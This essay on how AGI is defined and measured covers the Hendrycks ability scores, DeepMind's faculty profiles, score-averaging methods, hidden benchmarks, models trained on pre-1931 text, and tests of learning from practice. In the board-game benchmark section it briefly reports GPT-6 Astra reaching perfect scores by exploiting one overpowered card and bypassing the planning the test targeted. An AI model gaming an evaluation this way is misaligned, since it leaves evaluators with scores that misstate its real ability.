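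### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists derived this theory from more than a century of test results by looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already noted that the broad abilities roughly match the subfields of AI research.

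One standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains. They adapted the rest into ten abilities worth 10% each, so 100% means AGI:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
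| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. To test memory storage, for example, somebody might ask the model what they discussed yesterday. In one reasoning task, the model sorts cards and has to work out the sorting rule from being told whether each choice was right. GPT-5 got no credit for that kind of adaptation.

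These scores are out of date. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, and the paper on cognitive coevolution still used the 2025 figures in November. Newer models would probably score higher, but the year's mathematical discoveries couldn't have raised the score. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, which require only the ability of a well-educated adult.

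### A profile in place of a total

Google DeepMind's approach began in 2023 with Levels of AGI, a scale that rates a system by the share of skilled people it can beat (Todd, *Do we already have AGI?*). The scale doesn't include a list of tasks. To fill that gap, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes ten "cognitive faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties to work together.

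Evaluators would test a system on many private tasks for each faculty, and an independent group would audit the tasks and the results. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The evaluators would report the percentage of these people the system outperformed on each faculty. Epoch AI's index reduces a model's results to one number, whereas a DeepMind profile might show that a system outperforms 99% of people in reasoning but only 20% in social cognition.

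Burnell and colleagues expect a system that beats the median person on all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. This is a higher standard than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who score well on one faculty tend to score well on others, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, only about one person in eleven would meet the standard.

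So far the framework is mostly a plan, and the profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues found few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition, and many of the good tests that exist are public, so models may have trained on them. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Google announced a $200,000 contest in March to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions.

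The two groups also treat workarounds differently. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it huge amounts of text each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" that hides a weakness, and argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues look at what a system can do, regardless of how, and would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Under their approach, a model that kept good notes might count as having a good memory. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a calculator makes people more intelligent. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that the choice can matter a great deal.

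### Adding up uneven abilities

Suppose a system scores 0.9 on nine abilities and 0.1 on the tenth. Its average is 0.82, which sounds close to human level, but its weakest ability is almost absent. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, compares ways to combine such scores using the generalised mean

$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ and $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. The lower $p$ is, the more a weak ability pulls down the result:

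| Method | Value of $p$ | Combined score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 0.82 |
| Geometric mean | approaches 0 | 0.72 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | approaches −∞ | 0.10 |

The right way to combine scores depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. A model with a poor memory for facts can look them up, so an average may describe it fairly, but skill at calculus can't make up for forgetting each day's work overnight. Yet strict methods, such as the geometric mean and the minimum, give strange results for people. A deaf lawyer might score zero for auditory processing and therefore zero overall, despite clearly having general intelligence.

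GPT-5's zero for memory storage causes the same problem. Its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati replaces zeros with 0.0001% and gets 16%. Replacing them with 1% would give about 39%. Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%. Its arithmetic mean is 58% in the version of the scores Fourati used.

Fourati supports the 24% figure by pointing out that it is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% score on ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, since the two percentages measure different things. Models have since passed 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but few people would conclude that they are 95% of the way to AGI.

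The averaging method also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Fourati considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% of the human standard on memory storage instead of zero. The arithmetic mean would rise only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

The total also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that others could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5's 57% would fall to about 32%. They also warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing each ability's score as well as the total.

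A profile reports the ten abilities separately, but evaluators still have to combine the tasks within each one. GPT-5 scores 70% for reasoning if we take a weighted average of the parts of that ability. Fourati calculates a score of 19% using a weighted geometric mean, mostly because GPT-5 scores zero for adaptation.

Even if researchers agreed on a total score, the remaining points might not be equally hard to gain. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the necessary advances into ordinary engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models, and "paradigm shifts" on the scale of the Transformer. If memory storage needs a paradigm shift, the last ten points could take longer to gain than the previous fifty.

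### Do human categories fit machines?

Psychologists can test a person's memory with a few tasks because people who do well on some memory tasks usually do well on others. AI may not follow the same pattern. A language model can repeat a long document perfectly while the text is in its input and remember none of it in the next conversation. Few people have that combination, so tests designed for people might not detect it.

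Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think that some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for AI and that AI will probably have abilities people lack. For example, they had to add a category for perceiving text directly, because people can read only through a sense such as sight or touch. They call the framework a starting point and expect to revise it.

A better defence is that AGI is usually defined by comparison with people. If a system could do everything people can, it wouldn't matter whether its abilities fell into the same ten groups. But a test can include only a small sample of what people can do, and evaluators need some reason to think the sample represents the rest. For people, that reason is the known links between abilities. Researchers would have to establish similar links for AI, which is partly a question of construct validity. Desai and colleagues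 found that reasoning tests rank models much as knowledge tests do, which suggests that the human groups may not fit AI models well.

### Closed worlds and missing abilities

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue that benchmarks mostly measure competence in "closed worlds", where the task and the standard of success are clear. But people often have to act with conflicting goals, missing information and unclear rules. A search engine recalls more facts than anyone, and a spreadsheet calculates faster, but nobody calls either one AGI. They think good benchmark results are probably necessary for a claim of AGI, but not sufficient.

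Hendrycks and colleagues respond to a related complaint, that models can master a dataset without mastering the ability it is meant to test. Their definition is a set of task descriptions, and the questions in the paper are only examples. Testers can reword the questions, write new ones or use the best tests available at the time. This flexibility makes memorisation less useful, but two testers may give the same model different scores. It also doesn't answer Fletcher and Khan's objection, because a new question about a film or a triangle is as self-contained as the old one.

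*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, gives this one credit for fixing the ten areas in advance, so that a company can't pass by choosing the areas where its model is strong. But covering many areas doesn't show that a system can cope with new conditions, and the definition leaves out the ability to act autonomously. Burnell and colleagues recommend also testing systems on complete, realistic pieces of work. They think cognitive tests could help explain why a system fails at such work, though researchers still have to establish how weaknesses in each faculty affect performance.

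A list may also omit the ability that matters most. Benson-Tilsen's main candidate for that ability, forming concepts, does appear in DeepMind's framework as a kind of learning. But learning is one of the faculties for which Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests.

Creativity isn't a separate faculty in the framework, because people disagree about how to define it and judge its quality subjectively. Burnell and colleagues suggest testing abilities that contribute to it, such as switching between ways of thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues include tasks such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible, and GPT-4 earned two-thirds of the marks for that group. Someone who holds the new-ideas view could accept both sets of results and still doubt that a model could invent a useful mathematical concept.

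Both groups can reply that a system lacking an important ability should eventually fail at something people can do, and researchers can then add a test for it. This is a sensible way to improve a list, but it means a perfect score wouldn't be convincing until people had spent some time looking for such failures.

### Can an "AGI benchmark" exist?

On Epoch AI's podcast, the host asked Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski whether any benchmark could guarantee AGI if developers trained a model until it saturated that benchmark. Both the measuring claim and the training claim would be true of such a benchmark.

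Adamczewski doesn't find the term AGI very useful. AI is much better at some things than others, and it could transform the economy long before it can do everything people can. He would rather decide which abilities matter most and build benchmarks for those.

Burnham thinks someone could combine a wide range of benchmarks into one "mega-benchmark", though it would need many tasks and be very expensive. If a system passes all $n$ tasks drawn at random from some collection, we can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about $3/n$ of the whole collection. For 1,000 tasks, that limit is about 0.3%. But nobody has a list of everything people can do, so we can't draw tasks at random from it, and the limit doesn't hold if developers train their systems on the test tasks.

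Burnham therefore thinks an AGI benchmark would have to test generalisation. When a person does one task well, we can often infer that they will manage certain others, and the benchmark would have to show that the same is true of AI. One idea he has heard is to see how well a model plays whichever new video game is popular. Adamczewski worries that this would show only that the model generalises to other games, and might reveal little about how it would do as a temporary office worker.

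Burnham proposes keeping two very different tests secret, such as one of video games and one of dull office work, and seeing whether scores on both rise at the same time. If they did, he would take it as a sign that something interesting was emerging. He admits that the scores might also rise because a laboratory happened to buy a training environment much like one of the hidden tests.

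## Which results would tell the two views apart?

Burnham's pair of secret tests would help settle the argument about AGI only if the two sides disagree beforehand about how likely each result is. Scores should rise under both the training claim and the new-ideas view, so another pass is usually weak evidence for either.

### How far one result should move us

Bayes' rule can compare the two views directly. Let $A$ be the training claim, $B$ the new-ideas view and $R$ a result. Then

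$$\frac{P(A\mid R)}{P(B\mid R)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(R\mid A)}{P(R\mid B)}$$

In an example with invented numbers, someone considers the two views equally likely. They give a model an 80% chance of passing a certain test if the training claim is right and a 40% chance if the new-ideas view is right. A pass would raise their belief in the training claim from a half to two thirds. A failure would change it more, lowering it to a quarter.

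Now suppose the developer trained the model on the test's format, and that such a model passes 95% of the time whichever view is right. The last fraction is then 1, so a pass leaves belief at a half. Outsiders usually don't know whether the developer did this. If they consider both possibilities equally likely, the chances of a pass under the two views average 87.5% and 67.5%, and a pass raises belief in the training claim only to 56%.

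More tests don't necessarily help. Two independent passes like the first would make the odds 4 to 1, but if every model that passes one test also passes the other, the second pass adds nothing. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, so ten passes may provide little more evidence than one.

On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham argued that a benchmark is useful even if models saturate it on the day of its release, because it turns a vague impression of AI progress into numbers. That is a good reason to build one, but a score that both views predicted can't help us choose between them.

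### Hidden tests and new games

Scores in different fields may rise together because of a general ability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) also suggests that they may rise together because companies buy training data for each field separately. Hidden tests help distinguish between these explanations, since a company can't buy data for a test it doesn't know about.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) is one such test. A model must find the single best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI keeps the game's name, the prompt and the models' answers secret. The test has an open counterpart, Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles*. If scores rose on chess but stayed flat on the hidden game, targeted practice would be the likely cause.

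Models have improved at the hidden game too, and Epoch AI thinks developers are unlikely to have trained them specifically for it. Models also do nearly as well on MirrorCode in programming languages with little training data as in those with a lot. Both results suggest that reasoning skills carry over to tasks the models were not trained on. But the hidden game is well known, so their training data probably includes text about it, and finding the best move is a familiar kind of problem.

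Two hidden tests from unrelated fields would be more convincing. Suppose researchers ran both tests on ten pairs of models, with the models in each pair similar in age and size. If skills in the two fields were separate, the model that scored higher on one test would have an even chance of scoring higher on the other. The same model would score higher on both tests in at least nine of the ten pairs only about 1% of the time. If a general ability made the same model score higher on both tests 90% of the time, the chance of that result would be 74%. Observing it would therefore multiply the odds in favour of a general ability by nearly 70.

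It would help much less in deciding whether AGI needs new ideas, because a system that can apply familiar concepts broadly may still be unable to form new ones.

A new game can test models on something unfamiliar for a while, even if it isn't secret. Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which players build a deck as they fight, came out in March 2026. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes an early experiment with it, run because models might know the first game but not the sequel's new characters and cards. In October, Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen reported results on both games. Leading models won more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting but at most 20% at the hardest. By then players had been discussing the sequel for months, and it works much like the original, so these results show how well models extend what they know more than how they handle something unfamiliar.

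ARC-AGI-3 controls access more strictly. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, ARC Prize shows 55 of its games only to trusted partners and runs another private set on its own servers, so that each game is new to both people and AI. This keeps the games secret, but developers can still copy their style.

A more informative experiment would compare successive models on games that differ from familiar ones to varying degrees. If the training claim is right, practice on more varied games should eventually eliminate the drop in performance on unfamiliar games. If the new-ideas view is right, more practice should only shift the drop to even less familiar games.

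### Training on the past

A model can't remember a discovery if it was trained only on text written before the discovery. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) take a step toward such a test. Their model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. They wanted to know whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program one. They compared pairs of models, one trained on old text and the other on the modern web. They showed each model a few example Python programs and asked it to write new ones, with 100 attempts at every problem.

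The models trained on old text did far worse, though they improved slowly with size. Their only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understood inverse functions.

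Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, points out that a clever person from the 1930s could easily learn Python, and concludes that talkie can't really do so. The comparison with people is fair, but talkie's failure hardly favours the new-ideas view, because a model this small would probably fail on either view. The modern models had also read a lot of code. In addition, computers have to transcribe old text from scanned pages, and the errors they make hinder learning. In one experiment, learning from computer transcriptions was 30% as efficient as learning from human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

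Later knowledge also gets into the training data through misdated texts or modern introductions to old books. An earlier version of talkie gave answers that reflected Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Even a few pages on relativity could invalidate Hassabis's experiment. Levine and colleagues also introduced modern habits by using Claude to judge talkie's answers during later training, after which the earlier version answered in listicles.

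Another attempt, Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis, tests whether a model could work out quantum mechanics from text written before 1900. According to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, the model has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens, so its failures are even harder to interpret than talkie's.

Larger models trained on old text would be more informative. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would still be far less capable than the ones that made the discoveries of 2026, and a model limited to text from before 1911 would have less to train on. A relativity test with a model as capable as the 2026 ones may therefore have to wait until models need less data.

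Even then, a single success might be partly due to hints from experimenters who know the answer. A better test would cover many later inventions and count the model's wrong proposals as well as its right ones. Levine and colleagues suggest candidates including a 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines.

### Removing one concept

Researchers could avoid the shortage of old text by removing a single idea from modern text. Benson-Tilsen once suggested angular momentum, a measure of how much rotation an object has. For an object of mass $m$ moving in a circle of radius $r$ at speed $v$, it is

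$$L=mvr$$

If nothing twists the object, its angular momentum $L$ stays the same, so halving the radius doubles the speed. In the experiment, a model would train on text about momentum and rotation, but nothing about angular momentum, and would then get some examples and time to think. Benson-Tilsen said he would be surprised and impressed if it answered questions about angular momentum correctly. He contrasted this with learning a category such as "red and smaller than a microwave", which only combines two familiar properties.

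A commenter expected that a reasoning model of the near future would notice the quantity on its own, so the two sides predict different results for this experiment. It also bears on whether models and their training data already contain the important parts of thinking, which Demski identified as the probable crux of their disagreement.

Benson-Tilsen later decided he had specified the example badly. Physicists now define angular momentum with the cross product, a way of multiplying vectors that mathematicians developed after people had studied angular momentum in detail. It isn't clear whether the experimenters should delete the cross product too. They would need to delete enough to remove the clues without also removing tools the model needs. The experiment would also be expensive at full scale, and apparently nobody has run it.

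### Learning from less

Benson-Tilsen's prediction limits training data to ten times what a well-read adult has read. If that adult has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, the limit is 2 billion words. Even talkie was trained on roughly a hundred times that many.

A model that learned language efficiently would support Demski's view, and he thinks the BabyLM results point toward such a model. But it could still lack originality, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't think that a need for huge amounts of data proves AGI is far away. He would expect sudden gains in efficiency in particular fields shortly before AGI. For example, a model might invent much more interesting mathematics after seeing little or none.

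### Learning on the job

Both sides agree that AI learns poorly from experience, so the test is what happens as developers try to fix this. If ordinary training is enough, each generation of models should gain more from practice, and the gains should continue over longer jobs. If AI can't rework its understanding, keeping notes should help at first and then stop helping.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests this with an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. A model tries to reach 21 objectives in the opening part of the game. It gets ten attempts, can keep notes between them, and is scored on the better of the last two. To measure learning, Epoch AI compares this score with the same model's score when it has only two attempts.

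In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence of learning, even over 30 attempts. By October, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached five more objectives with ten attempts than with two, and other leading models had gained two or three. This is quick progress on learning from practice, which many people had listed as a basic limitation.

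The models may still stop learning early. Epoch AI found that models did little better with 18 attempts than with ten, whereas a person may need dozens to master the game. In July, independent auditors also saw models leave contradictions in their notes and record anecdotes instead of strategy. More capable models have since taken better notes.

GPT-6 Astra's results show how hard it is to decide what counts as learning. It got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid much of the planning the test was meant to measure. The best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned the card. Finding the trick was an achievement, though it may not have required a good understanding of the rest of the game.

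Ten attempts would take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours, so this tests learning over about a working week. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* covers more kinds of work, with 301 tasks in six sequences, and rewards systems that use what they learned earlier. The best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its earlier experience left in its input. It gained as much from experience as the same model did in Claude Code, a more elaborate harness.

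The only evidence about learning over months comes from case studies, such as Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. A better test would keep one copy of a model in the same job for six months and regularly compare it with a fresh copy. The experienced copy should outperform the fresh one by a growing margin, including on problems that its notes don't describe.

### A long plateau

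The new-ideas view would gain a lot of support if scores stayed flat for years while computing power kept growing, then rose when somebody introduced a new method. The test would have to be far from saturated, or the flat scores wouldn't be evidence for it. A plateau that researchers ended within months would fit Demski's belief that companies find new methods when they need them.

Nothing like this has happened to the overall trends, which have become steeper. Benson-Tilsen expected more computing power to unlock further abilities before progress levelled off, and he didn't say when it would level off, so the recent rise is only weak evidence against his view.

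Demski would count a failure to reach superintelligence by about 2030 as evidence against present methods. We can illustrate the strength of that evidence with invented numbers that match his overall estimate of a 30% chance of superintelligence by then. Suppose present methods have a 50% chance of being adequate, and superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 if they are and a 10% chance if they aren't. If it doesn't arrive, confidence that present methods are adequate should fall from 50% to 36%. For someone who had put the chance of arrival with adequate methods at 90% instead of 50%, it should fall to 10%.

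### How earlier indicators have fared

Forecasters can make such commitments before the results come in. At the end of a debate called *AI Timelines*, Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil numerically estimated how far each of several milestones would move their forecasts. This makes it harder to dismiss a milestone afterwards.

Most published lists are less exact. In early 2025, the writer Steve Newman described a fast and a slow path to AGI in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* and listed signs of the fast one. He expected major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. These are some of the main ones:

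| Sign of the fast path | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large further gains in reasoning | Clear in mathematics and programming |
| Similar gains where answers aren't clearly right or wrong | Mixed |
| Agents that can work for many hours | Clear on checkable tasks |
| Use well beyond early adopters | Partial; most US employees still don't use AI every day |
| Continued rapid growth in data centres | Clear |
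| A breakthrough as big as reasoning models every year | Hard for outsiders to judge |
| Continuous learning | Modest gains from note-taking |

The record looks more like the fast path than the slow one, especially for anything a computer can check. But two features Newman expected of the slow path are also visible: progress largely limited to neatly defined tasks, and AI speeding up the search for breakthroughs only about twofold. METR's estimate for Anthropic is similar to that second figure, though it doesn't measure the search for breakthroughs.

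Newman's list can't be used to decide between the training claim and the new-ideas view, because he thought even the fast path, with AGI in three or four years, would require at least one fundamentally new technique a year. If AGI arrived on that schedule, both the people who expected it soon and those who said it needed breakthroughs would have been right.

### What each side has agreed to count against it

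Benson-Tilsen has named more results that would surprise him than most people in this debate have. Besides his three predictions, he would be very surprised by an AI that started from formal logic, with no human mathematics, and reinvented most of the definitions mathematicians use. This would be a better test than solving a famous problem, since the system could not have taken the concepts from people. He would be much less surprised if such a system proved one well-known theorem, because that might need few new concepts.

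He has also claimed that no achievement of current AI is at once interesting (new and useful), superhuman, and general (reflecting an understanding the model can apply in other fields). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is clearly interesting and superhuman. To test whether it is also general, mathematicians could give Claude problems in distant fields where the proof's main ideas would help, without mentioning the connection. Repeated success would count against Benson-Tilsen's claim. He could reply that the problems were less distant than they looked, so he and the mathematicians would need to agree on the problems beforehand.

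Supporters of the training claim have committed themselves to less, because they can answer any failed test by pointing to the next attempt. Demski's date of about 2030 is an exception. He also expected the models of 2027 to do many of the things that make a smart PhD student interesting. He thought Benson-Tilsen would expect them to have more or less memorised every research paper but still be unable to write a new one.

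AI wrote new mathematics papers in 2026, so that version of the sceptical view has failed. But that version was Demski's guess about what Benson-Tilsen believed, and Benson-Tilsen replied that he had never said models had no flexible intelligence at all. As of August, Epoch AI's impression was that mathematicians still saw AI's insights as the sort people regularly have.
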